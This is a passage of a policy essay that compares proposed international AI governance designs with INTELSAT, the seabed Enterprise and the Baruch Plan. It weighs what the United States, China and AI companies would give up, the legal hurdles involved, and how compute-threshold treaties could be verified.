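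*Cold War to Code War*, an essay by the campaign group ControlAI, takes the Baruch Plan as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. The Non-Proliferation Treaty complicates this, because about 190 states joined it and most of them gave up the right to build nuclear weapons. The holdouts were states that already had such weapons or badly wanted them. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. That seems a fair reading of one case, but the more feasible arrangement left the leading programmes alone.

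### Where AI differs

The comparison holds best for the structure of the bargain. The peaceful and military uses of AI, like those of atomic energy, require mostly the same work, and a ban on training above a compute threshold avoids judging motives much as the 1946 plan's ban on private uranium mines did. The leading state again has the most to lose by going first. But the second state is closer this time. MIRI estimates that a Chinese company could catch up within about six months of an American pause, whereas the Soviet test came three years after Baruch's speech. Washington would therefore be giving up a smaller lead, but the parties would have less time to build controls before that lead disappeared.

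The clearest difference between atomic energy in 1946 and AI today is ownership. The American government owned Oak Ridge and Hanford, its main atomic plants, so a president could offer to transfer them. Private companies own the leading American AI laboratories and their models, and a government that promised to hand them over would first have to buy, regulate or seize them. Atomic energy also had few customers in 1946, while businesses worldwide already use AI. The consultants could keep their proposed monopoly small partly because uranium had only limited commercial use.

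Uranium also suited the consultants because rich deposits were rare and nobody could make a bomb without it. AI chips are as necessary for a large training run, and their narrow supply chain offers a similar point of control. But millions of chips are already in data centres in many countries, where ordinary work would run alongside any forbidden training. A treaty that began today would have to account for these chips as well as new production.

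The plan to spread plants among countries is the hardest part to apply to an AI laboratory. It worked in theory because a government that seized an enrichment plant would still need about a year to make the material and build the weapons. A government that seized a data centre holding a finished model's weights could run the model at once. It could also steal a copy of the weights, and other countries would see no seizure to warn them. Placing laboratory sites in several countries would give each host more security against the others, as it would have in 1946, but it would also create more copies of the weights to guard.

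Zaidi and Dafoe note two further differences that make an AI agreement look harder. More nuclear weapons gain a state little once it can be sure of striking back after an attack, while AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being worth having. Everyone in 1946 had also seen what nuclear weapons did to two cities, while AI has no comparable example. Even so, the negotiators at the Atomic Energy Commission could not agree on who should disarm first.

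## Satellites and the deep seabed: what happened to two other international operators

After the Baruch Plan, governments twice more disputed whether an international body should be the only operator in its field. INTELSAT, founded in 1964, owned and ran communications satellites and had a near-monopoly on the international market for over a decade. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea established the Enterprise as a mining company for all countries. It was meant to collect metals from the ocean floor but has never done so. The United States wanted an exclusive operator for satellites, where an American company would manage it, and opposed one for the seabed, where developing states would have had the most votes.

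### An operator with one dominant member

In the early 1960s the United States trailed the Soviet Union in crewed spaceflight but led it in communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the historical study behind its "Intelsat for AGI" proposal, gives three main reasons why the United States wanted a shared global system: it wanted a quick success in the space race, it wanted influence in developing countries, and it expected that AT&T, which handled almost all American international telephone calls, would otherwise build a system that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with some directors appointed by the president. Telephone and telegraph carriers could buy half the shares, so AT&T, which had hoped to build its own system, could invest in COMSAT.

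The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966), signed by governments in August 1964, made COMSAT the system's manager. Members shared an estimated cost of $200 million, and each had votes equal to its share. The United States had 61.0% according to the agreement's annex (Forethought puts it at 60.1%), Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each.

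Nothing could pass without American votes. On fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite, budgets and large contracts, the United States also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so at first at least one European member had to agree. If members could not settle certain urgent matters within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5, which those three could supply without a European member. Later entrants could take no more than 17% in total, which would reduce every founder's share in proportion but still leave the United States with about 50.6%.

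European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology. By joining, they got satellite service, a return on their investment, and royalty-free use within the system of inventions made under its contracts. They could also leave on three months' notice. The most important concession was a promise to negotiate permanent arrangements, which members hoped to bring into force by 1970. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted poor terms for a few years, hoping to bargain from a stronger position later.

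The United States could have launched satellites alone, but it would have needed foreign governments to build or permit ground stations and to agree on radio frequencies. Forethought also points out that a system imposed by Washington would have made poor propaganda. By 1969, five years after INTELSAT was founded, its satellites covered the whole world. The Soviet Union stayed out and proposed its own network, Intersputnik, which never grew large.

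### How rivals got in

The 1964 agreement aimed at a "single" global system, but none of its articles forbade members from building another. Schwartz writes in the law-review article *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* (1986) that the negotiators relied on verbal understandings to prevent this. American control of rockets was a stronger barrier. Forethought's timeline lists a 1965 presidential memorandum that barred US launches of communications satellites outside INTELSAT, and Europe had no suitable rocket of its own until Ariane flew in 1979.

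Changes in satellite technology had already weakened the case for exclusivity. Early planners thought a global system might need 20 to 50 satellites in low orbits, which only worldwide cooperation could have paid for and coordinated. INTELSAT's first satellite, launched in 1965, showed that a satellite could instead stay above one point on the equator. Three of these could cover the globe, so a region could afford its own. The United States also undermined its own position when it proposed separate satellites for its domestic traffic.

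In the talks on the permanent agreement, the United States asked members to promise not to use any other system for international public traffic. France led a group that wanted regional systems, partly because it thought too few contracts went outside the United States. The compromise required a member planning a separate system to first consult the Assembly of Parties, where each state had one vote, to avoid interference with INTELSAT's signals or "significant economic harm". The Assembly could reply only with recommendations, and satellites built solely for national security were exempt.

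The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), signed in 1971 and in force from 1973, also reduced American control. COMSAT's management contract would end after six years, and no governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. Important decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, so a governor with 40% could block them under that rule. But the board could also act if all but three governors agreed, regardless of their share of the votes, so the United States needed three other governors on its side to be sure of stopping a decision.

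INTELSAT did not use the consultation rule to stop anyone. By 1986, Schwartz reports, its members had considered six separate international systems, including a European one, an Arab one and Algeria's use of Intersputnik, and had found that none would do significant harm. Some of these findings were easy to defend. The Arab states' traffic, for example, would otherwise have gone over land lines, so INTELSAT was not losing customers. But the Assembly judged each system separately, which is a poor way to detect the combined effect of many small exceptions.

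The more serious competition came from the United States. By 1984 five American companies had applied to carry international traffic on their own satellites. Schwartz describes a conflict over INTELSAT's prices. INTELSAT charged every user of a service the same price per unit, however much it bought. This helped poor countries, but heavy users wanted cheaper bulk capacity, small dishes on their own premises and private networks for their offices. In November 1984 President Reagan declared that the national interest required separate systems, and in 1985 the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, conditionally authorised them. At first these systems could not connect to the public telephone network, which protected INTELSAT's main business.

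During the negotiations, the United States wanted INTELSAT's board to have binding power over rival systems. After failing to get it, the United States took the view that it could ignore a negative recommendation if it had consulted in good faith. On that reading, it could license competitors without leaving the organisation or breaking the agreement.

The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988, and during the 1990s cables took over telephone calls between fixed points. Competition forced INTELSAT to cut its prices in rich countries, and its rules forbade it to charge poor countries more for the same service, so their prices fell too. Forethought notes that poor countries would have paid much more without those rules, and gives this as one reason why rich members stopped supporting the organisation. The other is that winning over developing countries became much less important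 to Washington after the Cold War ended. INTELSAT transferred five satellites to a new Dutch company in 1998 and the rest of its system to a private company in 2001. The preamble to the amended treaty, ITSO's *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, attributes the transfer to increased competition.

ITSO, the small intergovernmental body that remained to supervise the company's public-service duties, now depends on the company for money. ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining all TORS* (2026), a paper on the terms of reference for a review of ITSO's future, includes ways to ensure that the company provides the minimum funding ITSO needs. SES, a satellite operator based in Luxembourg, bought the company in 2025.

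### The Enterprise and its reserved sites

The seabed dispute began with manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps containing nickel, copper and cobalt that lie on the deep Pacific floor, outside any country's waters. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed treating the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the common heritage of mankind. The General Assembly adopted that principle in 1970 without settling who could mine.

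Developing states wanted an international authority to have the exclusive right to mine the deep seabed, through its own company, the Enterprise. They hoped to share the profits and gain skills, and some that mined the same metals on land also wanted to limit production. The industrial states, whose companies were developing the equipment, wanted an authority that would do little more than license miners. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, backed a compromise under which the Enterprise and licensed miners would both mine, and he offered to help finance the Enterprise.

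The 1982 convention turned this into the parallel system. A company or state applying for a contract had to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority, which administers the seabed for the convention's members, would reserve one part for the Enterprise or for developing states, and the applicant could mine the other. Since the applicant did not know which part it would keep, it had no reason to divide the good ore unequally. The Enterprise would also receive a site that the applicant had paid to survey.

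The Enterprise needed money and equipment to mine a reserved site, and the convention provided for both. Member states had to fund its first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts, with each state's share based on its United Nations dues. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable mining technology on the open market, contractors had to sell it theirs on fair commercial terms. The Enterprise could also be exempt from payments to the Authority for up to ten years.

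The convention left the boundary between the two kinds of miner open to revision. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference would review the system. If the members could not agree within another five years, three-quarters of them could adopt and ratify amendments that would bind all members. A state that accepted a parallel system might therefore later be bound, without its consent, to one that favoured the Enterprise much more. AI proposals that let a council reclassify systems or lower a compute threshold carry the same risk.

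### The American refusal and the 1994 rewrite

The conference adopted the convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and in July President Reagan announced that he would not sign. His administration objected to the seabed provisions, especially because they required the sale of technology, limited production, could be amended without American consent, and, in its view, gave the United States too little say in decisions relative to its interests and contribution. Britain and West Germany did not sign either.

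A 1980 law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, already allowed the US government to license American companies to explore and mine beyond national waters. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration issued exploration licences to four consortia in 1984. Several other industrial countries passed similar laws and agreed to avoid overlapping claims. The best-equipped companies could therefore work outside the convention, but weak metal prices and doubts about their legal title discouraged them from going ahead.

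By the early 1990s enough states had ratified the convention to bring it into force, but most of the countries that were supposed to finance the Enterprise were not among them. Negotiators therefore rewrote the seabed rules in an agreement of July 1994. The agreement released member states from any duty to fund an Enterprise mine and dropped the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits, and the power to impose a new system after the review. It also put the Enterprise under the same obligations as other contractors and required it to start with joint ventures. The Authority's secretariat would do the Enterprise's work until the Authority's council made the Enterprise independent.

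The reserved sites remained, but the contractor that had surveyed a site got the first chance to become the Enterprise's partner there. If the Enterprise did not apply to work a site within a set period, normally at least fifteen years, the contractor could apply for it, provided it offered the Enterprise a partnership. Most industrial states then joined. President Clinton signed the 1994 agreement and sent it to the Senate with the convention, but the Senate has never voted on them.

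### Where the seabed stood in 2026

The Enterprise had an interim director-general by 2026, but no mine or money to build one. Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian company, proposed a joint venture with the Enterprise in 2012, but the Authority's council decided that it was too early for the Enterprise to operate independently. Developing states have instead used some of the reserved sites by sponsoring companies that want to explore them. Nauru and Tonga, for instance, sponsored subsidiaries of The Metals Company, another Canadian company. The system was designed to give poor countries their own mining company, but so far some of them have received fees and a claim to future royalties from other companies.

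At the start of 2026 the Authority still had no rules for commercial mining, after more than a decade of drafting. Rather than wait for them, President Trump ordered officials in April 2025 to speed up permits under the 1980 law, and within days an American subsidiary of The Metals Company applied for one. The proposed mining area included a site for which the parent company's Nauruan subsidiary held an exploration contract from the Authority. In January 2026 NOAA changed its rules so that a company could apply for exploration and commercial mining together. The Authority's secretary-general objected that no state could lawfully license mining on the international seabed on its own, while the United States maintained that the convention did not bind countries outside it.

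### Money, technology and the way out

| | INTELSAT | The Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Members, roughly according to use; the United States began with 61% | Members were to pay according to their United Nations dues; since 1994 none has had to |
| Who held the technology | At first American companies and agencies | Companies from industrial states, several of which stayed out |
| Who could leave | Any member, on three months' notice | Any member of the convention, on a year's notice; the United States never joined |
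| What happened to exclusivity | A near-monopoly that rivals wore down, then privatisation | Given up before signature in favour of the parallel system |

At INTELSAT, the largest user paid the most and had the most votes. The United States, which then paid a quarter of the United Nations' regular budget, would have been the Enterprise's largest funder without a comparable share of the votes. American officials accepted INTELSAT as an exclusive operator that they could direct, but rejected the Enterprise, which would have had only partial privileges and which they could not direct. France, which did not control INTELSAT, made a similar calculation about satellites. A government's support for an exclusive AI laboratory is therefore likely to depend heavily on who would run it, and may not outlast a change in control.

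Forethought calls INTELSAT proof that a multilateral project can build a commercially and strategically important technology and achieve its aims. The history supports that claim for the first decade or so. It also shows allies joining a body that one country dominated when they lacked a realistic alternative and could renegotiate later. It is much weaker evidence that a monopoly can last, because the United States licensed competitors to INTELSAT once American companies wanted to compete.

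Neither case tested the hardest demand of a monopoly design, that states close their existing programmes. European governments had no commercial satellite systems to shut down in 1964, and nobody was mining the seabed in 1982. The nearest equivalent was AT&T, which had launched an experimental satellite and planned a whole system. It gave up that plan before the international negotiations began, under an American law that let it buy shares in the replacement. That may be a useful precedent for compensating AI companies, but AT&T was already closely regulated and depended on the government for rockets.

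Exclusivity may also be easier to maintain for AI than it was for satellites. A competing satellite cost INTELSAT revenue but put nobody in danger, so members had little reason to fight over it. Governments that thought a rival laboratory might build something catastrophic would have a stronger motive to enforce a ban. But they would also have more reason to break one if, as Forethought expects, AGI is worth far more than satellites and has more important military uses.

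Two cases are too few to separate these influences. INTELSAT lost its position as cables improved, the Cold War ended and US policy changed, and any one of these might have been enough. The Enterprise lost its privileges, but by the start of 2026 nobody else had begun commercial nodule mining either, so it may be idle as much because of the price of nickel as because of the treaty.

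## What each design would require the United States, China and the companies to give up

Unlike INTELSAT's founders, the United States and China already run the programmes that a monopoly would close, mostly inside private companies, so both countries would have to give something up as soon as the monopoly began. They would give up much less under a coexistence design, though how much less depends on what the companies have built and what they hope to earn from it.

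### Money and machines

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spend more on data centres than almost anyone else. Their planned capital spending for 2026 totalled $720 to 740 billion on 30 October, up from about $640 billion in January (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Amazon planned $220 billion, Alphabet $195 to 205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 to 145 billion.

Not all of this is for frontier development. The same data centres host ordinary websites and run finished models for customers, and the companies do not publish how they divide the machines. Many of the data centres would therefore still be useful under a ban on large training runs. But the companies are building in the expectation that models will keep improving, and they are spending more than they earn. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined free cash flow of −$45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026,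 down from $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

Lenders would share the loss. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The article also cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the largest data-centre operators could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, so a ban a year later would strand much more investment.

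The clearest revenue figures come from the companies that rent out computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion, about twice as much as a year before, and Microsoft's Azure took in $33.2 billion, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Finance.ua reports that Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion. These sums include much non-AI computing, so they overstate what the three cloud businesses earn from AI. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, could also fall back on advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to sustain them.

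In November 2025 the Oxford Martin School estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. By its count, China's known clusters had the equivalent of 231,000 H100 chips in October 2025, a little over a fifth of the American total. Both sets of figures predate 2026 spending.

### Training runs, data centres and chips

MAGIC's limit of 10^24 FLOP would require much larger cuts in the United States than in China. The developer of Grok 4 would have to shrink its largest training runs about five-hundredfold. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known Chinese models of 2025, used about 4×10^24 FLOP, only four times the limit. Some Chinese runs were probably larger, and these figures are now out of date for both countries, but the limit would eliminate an advantage in training scale that American companies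 have paid for.

The threshold in Intelsat for AGI is above both of those models, so American companies would give up only later growth. The plan would put half of the project's own computing power in the United States, which would keep much of the construction there. But every founder would have access to the kill switches, so Washington would have to accept that foreign governments could turn off computers in the United States.

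Chipmakers would lose some sales under MAGIC's export controls, while domestic companies could keep the chips they owned. Scher and colleagues propose a halt that goes much further. Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities it had declared to the coalition. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would then need permission to move chips or destroy broken ones. A monopoly would probably need similar controls to be enforceable.

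Coexistence requires none of this from the United States or China, and the partnership in the Oxford Martin School blueprint might even bring American chipmakers new orders.

### Staff, secrets and weights

The companies would in effect lose their most valuable employees to MAGIC, because researchers who wanted to keep working on the largest models could do so only there.

A halt would end some careers. Article VIII of the draft treaty on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts research that makes frontier models more capable or cheaper to train. It also restricts methods for training across scattered or consumer computers, work on kinds of AI other than machine learning, and advances in making AI chips. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

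The notes to *Article IX* of the same draft cite the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists civilian research to do. The Center grew out of a 1991 American programme to secure the former Soviet Union's weapons. The precedent is only partly helpful, because those scientists had lost their salaries when the Soviet state collapsed, whereas AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world and would lose income. However, AI researchers could more easily find other work in software, most of which the draft leaves legal.

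Trade secrets would be harder to protect. Under the halt, anyone planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first have to show the coalition all the training code and data, and would have to provide copies of the model on request. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run, so a Chinese inspector could read an American company's code and then refuse its run, and an American inspector could do the same in China. Scher and colleagues propose access logs and a ban on taking data away, but these would not stop inspectors from remembering useful ideas.

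The treaty text for Intelsat for AGI does not settle whether a contractor must also hand over models and methods it already had. The weights would be encrypted and divided among the founders, if technically feasible, and the founders could decrypt them only if two-thirds agreed. The American government would then need five other governments' consent to decrypt a model that an American company had trained in an American data centre. Under coexistence, companies outside the partnership would keep their secrets and weights but might lose some staff to it.

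### Military use, revenue and release

None of the monopoly proposals exempts armies from the limit on training. This would affect work already under way, since the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in mid-2025. Under MAGIC, a defence ministry could presumably keep using its existing models but could not commission a larger one. Forethought adds limits on use. Its promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, read strictly, could rule out AI-assisted spying on foreign computer networks, and its promise not to use AI to persecute people at home would constrain China's domestic surveillance. Intelligence agencies would probably fight for a narrower reading.

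Under the halt, companies could keep selling existing models but could barely improve them, because it forbids retraining an older model with more than 10^23 FLOP. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the halt's main ceiling, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Competition from these free models would push down the prices of ageing paid ones. Companies would get more under Intelsat for AGI, but those that lost the contract could share in its profits only by investing in a competitor.

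Intelsat for AGI would give its members control over release, which matters commercially because a company that can launch first gets the customers. Companies do not fully control release now. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that a narrow group of people increasingly decides who may use frontier models, when and on what terms, and treats these decisions as a matter of national security. A company that already waits for its government's approval would lose less by submitting to an international body than one that releases whatever it likes.

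The table shows what the United States, China and their companies would give up, share or keep. "Halt" refers to the first stage of the proposal by Scher and colleagues, and "coexistence" refers to the Oxford Martin School blueprint, with the United States and China outside the partnership.

| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Halt | Coexistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training programmes | Surrendered above 10^24 FLOP | Surrendered above 10^27 FLOP without approval | Surrendered above 10^24 FLOP, supervised above 10^22 | Untouched |
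| Planned data centres | Kept, but cloud providers refuse large runs | Kept; founders share control of the project's own sites | Kept as declared and monitored sites | Untouched |
| Chips | Kept; no sales to outsiders | Kept; only members are sure of buying the best | Kept, with larger clusters moved to monitored sites | Untouched |
| Staff | Leading researchers move to MAGIC | Contractor's staff work for the project | Barred from some research | Free to stay or join |
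| Trade secrets and weights | New frontier work belongs to MAGIC | Project owns what it pays for; founders share the weights | Shared with inspectors for supervised runs | Untouched |
| Military and intelligence uses | No exemption from the training limit | Training limit, plus promises about use | No exemption from the training limit | Untouched |
| Revenue | Surrendered for later frontier models | Shared with investors and states | Kept from existing models | Untouched, with a new competitor |
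| Control over release | Surrendered for frontier models | Shared by vote | Kept for existing models | Untouched |

### Why the burden is unequal

Under a total ban, the United States would give up its lead and China would give up its chance to catch up. These losses are hard to compare. The American lead is worth money and security today, but it is short, at six months by Scher and colleagues' estimate. China might never catch up anyway, but the ban would lock it in second place if it also stopped China from closing the gap in chips. The restriction on chip research in the draft *Article VIII* could do this if it covers Chinese attempts to copy what Taiwanese factories already make.

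A cap that neither country has reached also affects the leader first. At the chip speed assumed earlier, all the known American clusters of October 2025 together could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 27 days, while the Chinese clusters would need about 125 days. Nobody trains on every chip in a country at once, but because of this gap, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would constrain American companies while their Chinese competitors still had room to grow.

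Voting power can make up for some of this. The halt gives the United States and China equal vetoes, so China would gain parity in governing AI despite having about a fifth as many chips. By contrast, the Forethought design would require China to stop its frontier programme at 10^27 FLOP in return for about 1% of the project's equity, against 52% for the United States, if every country were in good standing. India would get about the same share as China, because shares depend partly on population, but it would have nothing to stop because it has no training runs of that size.

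A monopoly would therefore require most countries to give up little. Hausenloy and colleagues expect states that would otherwise be bystanders to gain real influence over AI through MAGIC, though no voting rule guarantees it. A halt would require more of these states. Germany would have to declare its Jupiter supercomputer, and any university or hospital with a cluster larger than 16 H100s would come under international monitoring, even in countries that have never trained a frontier model.

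A ban would also affect companies unequally. Microsoft and Amazon could still rent out computers for running existing models. A company that sells only its own frontier models would lose its next product, and its investors would lose the growth they had paid for. A company that had fallen behind might privately welcome a ban that stopped its rivals.

### Legal steps in the United States

An American president can sign a monopoly treaty but cannot put it into effect alone. Two-thirds of the senators present would have to consent, which means as many as 67 votes. The Law of the Sea Convention has been waiting for that vote since 1994. Congress could instead approve an agreement by simple majorities in both chambers. A president could also act without Congress, but a successor could reverse the decision. In 2023, for example, President Biden introduced a rule that companies must report very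 large training runs, and President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025.

Even a ratified treaty would need legislation before it could stop a private company. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty does not automatically become binding federal law inside the country. The Court also ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Washington could start by denying federal contracts to companies that exceed the limit, but a company willing to do without those contracts could still exceed it.

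*Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines the lawsuits that American legislation could face if it required licences for AI models or classified AI research as secret. It covers free speech under the First Amendment, the rules for how agencies make decisions, and the Fourteenth Amendment, and concludes that effective regulation is possible if legislators draft it carefully. Research bans look the most exposed on free-speech grounds because a ban on publishing a better training method, unlike a compute limit, regulates what people may tell each other. An appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer code.

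American courts might also not enforce a limit that an international body tightened later. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, as binding domestic law. It noted that doing so would raise constitutional questions about handing legislative power to an international body. Congress could avoid the problem by voting on each change, but that would be slow when algorithms improve every year.

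The government might also have to pay companies, because the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when it takes private property, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. A law that obliged OpenAI to transfer its weights to an international laboratory would almost certainly lead to a claim. A law that only forbade larger training runs would be easier to defend, since the Court decided in 1887 that Kansas owed nothing to a brewer whose business it had made illegal. Congress combined both methods in 1946, when it made the government the owner of all fissile material and cancelled private patents on making it, with compensation for the inventors. But few companies depended on atomic energy then, and compensation for AI would cost much more. Contracts and shares, as in Intelsat for AGI, may be cheaper than compensation because companies would accept them voluntarily.

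Limits on the government's own programmes would be legally simpler. President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme by his own decision in 1969, and Congress can refuse to fund any project. The difficulty would be persuading the armed forces and intelligence agencies to stop work they believed a rival was continuing in secret.

### Control over firms, provinces and the army in China

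In China the legal obstacles are lower, and the difficulty is making the decision last. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress would ratify a treaty if the Communist Party's leaders wanted it to. Those leaders can also stop a company abruptly. In November 2020 regulators blocked the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before its shares were due to start trading.

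*A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators that are largely independent of politicians and can revoke licences or close companies. The Ant case shows why this approach fits China badly. Chinese regulators have great power over companies with the leadership's support but little without it, so they could not hold the state itself to a treaty. China's civil nuclear industry may be a better model. Its regulators answer to the state, but they are technically competent and work with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit some Chinese plants.

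Local governments in China are a separate problem, because they compete for investment and officials who have attracted an AI laboratory or a data centre have reasons to protect it from inspectors. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, has strong backing in Anhui province, and Guizhou has built its growth plans partly on data centres. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described how central and local authorities bargain in the 1980s, and later research on pollution has measured the effects. Michael Greenstone and three other economists found that reported levels of one common pollutant rose by 35% after Chinese cities switched to automatic air monitors, which were harder for local officials to tamper with.

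That study supports the worry about local officials, but it also shows that Beijing can reduce the problem when it cares enough. The central government paid for the monitors and sent its own inspection teams into the provinces. It would have to make a similar effort for AI, though large data centres would be easier to find than thousands of small factories. Companies could still split their work into runs below the threshold or use chips bought on the grey market. Party committees inside technology firms might report such evasion if their superiors rewarded them for it, but a committee that also benefits from the company's success might keep quiet.

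China's military research would be the hardest part to close. The People's Liberation Army answers to the Party's Central Military Commission, so the civilian ministries that regulate AI cannot simply order an army laboratory to stop. China has also encouraged companies and universities to share technology with the army, which makes it hard to separate a civilian training run from a military one. International nuclear inspectors in China see only civil plants that the government has put forward, and an AI treaty that relied on the same arrangement would leave out the army's computers.

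## Verifying a total ban and verifying a cap

When a treaty exempts an army's computers from inspection, the damage depends on how many chips the army would need to break the treaty. If the treaty forbids even fairly small training runs, a violator could hide one in a few rooms of an office building, but if it forbids only the largest, the violator has to hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town. The height of the compute threshold therefore matters to inspectors at least as much as the choice between a total ban and a cap.

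### What an inspector must establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper published before formal peer review, divides verification into four checks. It assumes that the owners of large computers declare what they own and what they do with it. An inspector then checks that the owners did the work they declared, that this work obeyed the rule, that the declared computers did no other large job, and that no large computers went undeclared. A violator will exploit the weakest check, so good meters at the declared sites are of little use if nobody can find the undeclared ones.

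Under a total ban, inspectors have to determine whether anyone is conducting a large training run outside the joint laboratory. Any such run is a violation, whatever the model is for, much as private uranium mining would have been under the 1946 plan. Inspectors therefore spend most of their effort searching for undeclared computers and for training hidden among the permitted work of declared ones.

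Under a cap, large training runs are legal up to a set size, so the inspector has to measure how many operations each one used. Some designs also require the inspector to establish what the run was for. Forethought's treaty text allows runs above 10^27 FLOP only if the model cannot meaningfully automate AI research. Checking this means testing the model for that ability, and Baker and colleagues warn that existing evaluations of AI risks are limited. The treaty text does not describe how the organisation would check either these approved runs or the countries that must "verifiably" stay below the limit.

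If a ban allows exceptions, inspectors must again check what a model is for. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring above 10^22, but it lets its technical body authorise larger runs for activities it judges safe, such as self-driving vehicles or medical technology. For each exception, an inspector would have to confirm that the model was limited to its authorised use, such as medicine.

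A joint laboratory that coexists with unlimited national programmes needs none of these checks. Its members may want to audit each other's contributions, but nobody has to know how large anyone else's training run was.

### How much a violator has to hide

An H100 chip can do at most about 10^15 operations a second with the 16-bit numbers that developers commonly use for training. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data and for one another, so a reasonable working figure is 4×10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.5×10^19 a day. At that speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 1,000 chips about 29 days, and a run of 10^27 FLOP takes 100,000 chips about 290 days.

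These times depend on how one counts operations and how heavily the chip is used. Scher and colleagues assume a higher rate of use and 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles about twice as fast, so their times are about 40% as long. Their draft counts the operations a developer performed or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers cannot lower their total by choosing a different format. Miotti's 2023 treaty draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, that would leave out much of the arithmetic in a modern training run.

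A patient violator needs fewer chips than these examples suggest. The table shows how many H100s could reach each limit in a year of continuous work. The prices are based on the 2025 cost of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. The power figures assume 700 watts per chip and exclude servers and cooling.

| Limit on training compute | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Price of the chips | Power for the chips |
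|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | about 80 | $2.5 million | 55 kilowatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 800 | $25 million | 550 kilowatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 8,000 | $250 million | 5.5 megawatts |
| 10^27 FLOP | about 80,000 | $2.5 billion | 55 megawatts |

Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 are probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect that sites with fewer than 100 may become quite difficult to find. Their own ban is therefore at the difficult end of the table, while Forethought's limit is at the easy end.

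MIRI's draft agreement requires owners to place any cluster larger than 16 H100s under monitoring, rather than relying on inspectors to spot suspicious runs. Sixteen chips could reach the monitoring line of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, but would need five years to reach the ban's limit of 10^24, or two years on MIRI's faster assumption. If the rule works, nobody outside the monitored sites has enough chips to break the ban in a useful time. Inspectors would then have to account for nearly every large group of AI chips in the world.

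The RAND study by Baker and colleagues covers only computing on the scale of thousands of chips for several months. A run on 3,000 chips for three months comes to about 9×10^24 FLOP, nine times the MIRI limit of 10^24. They add that it may be more practical to monitor only activity on the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips. Their optimism about verification therefore applies to high thresholds and is not enough to show that a ban at 10^24 FLOP could be verified.

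### Registers and declared sites

Chipmakers, distributors and server companies already have sales records, and large AI companies often advertise their biggest data centres, but no international register of AI chips exists. Under the MIRI draft, each member would list the location, type and number of chips in every cluster above the 16-chip limit, with serial numbers where possible. It would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips.

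New chips would be the easier part. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make the main processors for all AI chips. Inspectors at those factories could count everything that left. He admitted that the number is hard to check, and the written draft notes that China has its own emerging supply chain.

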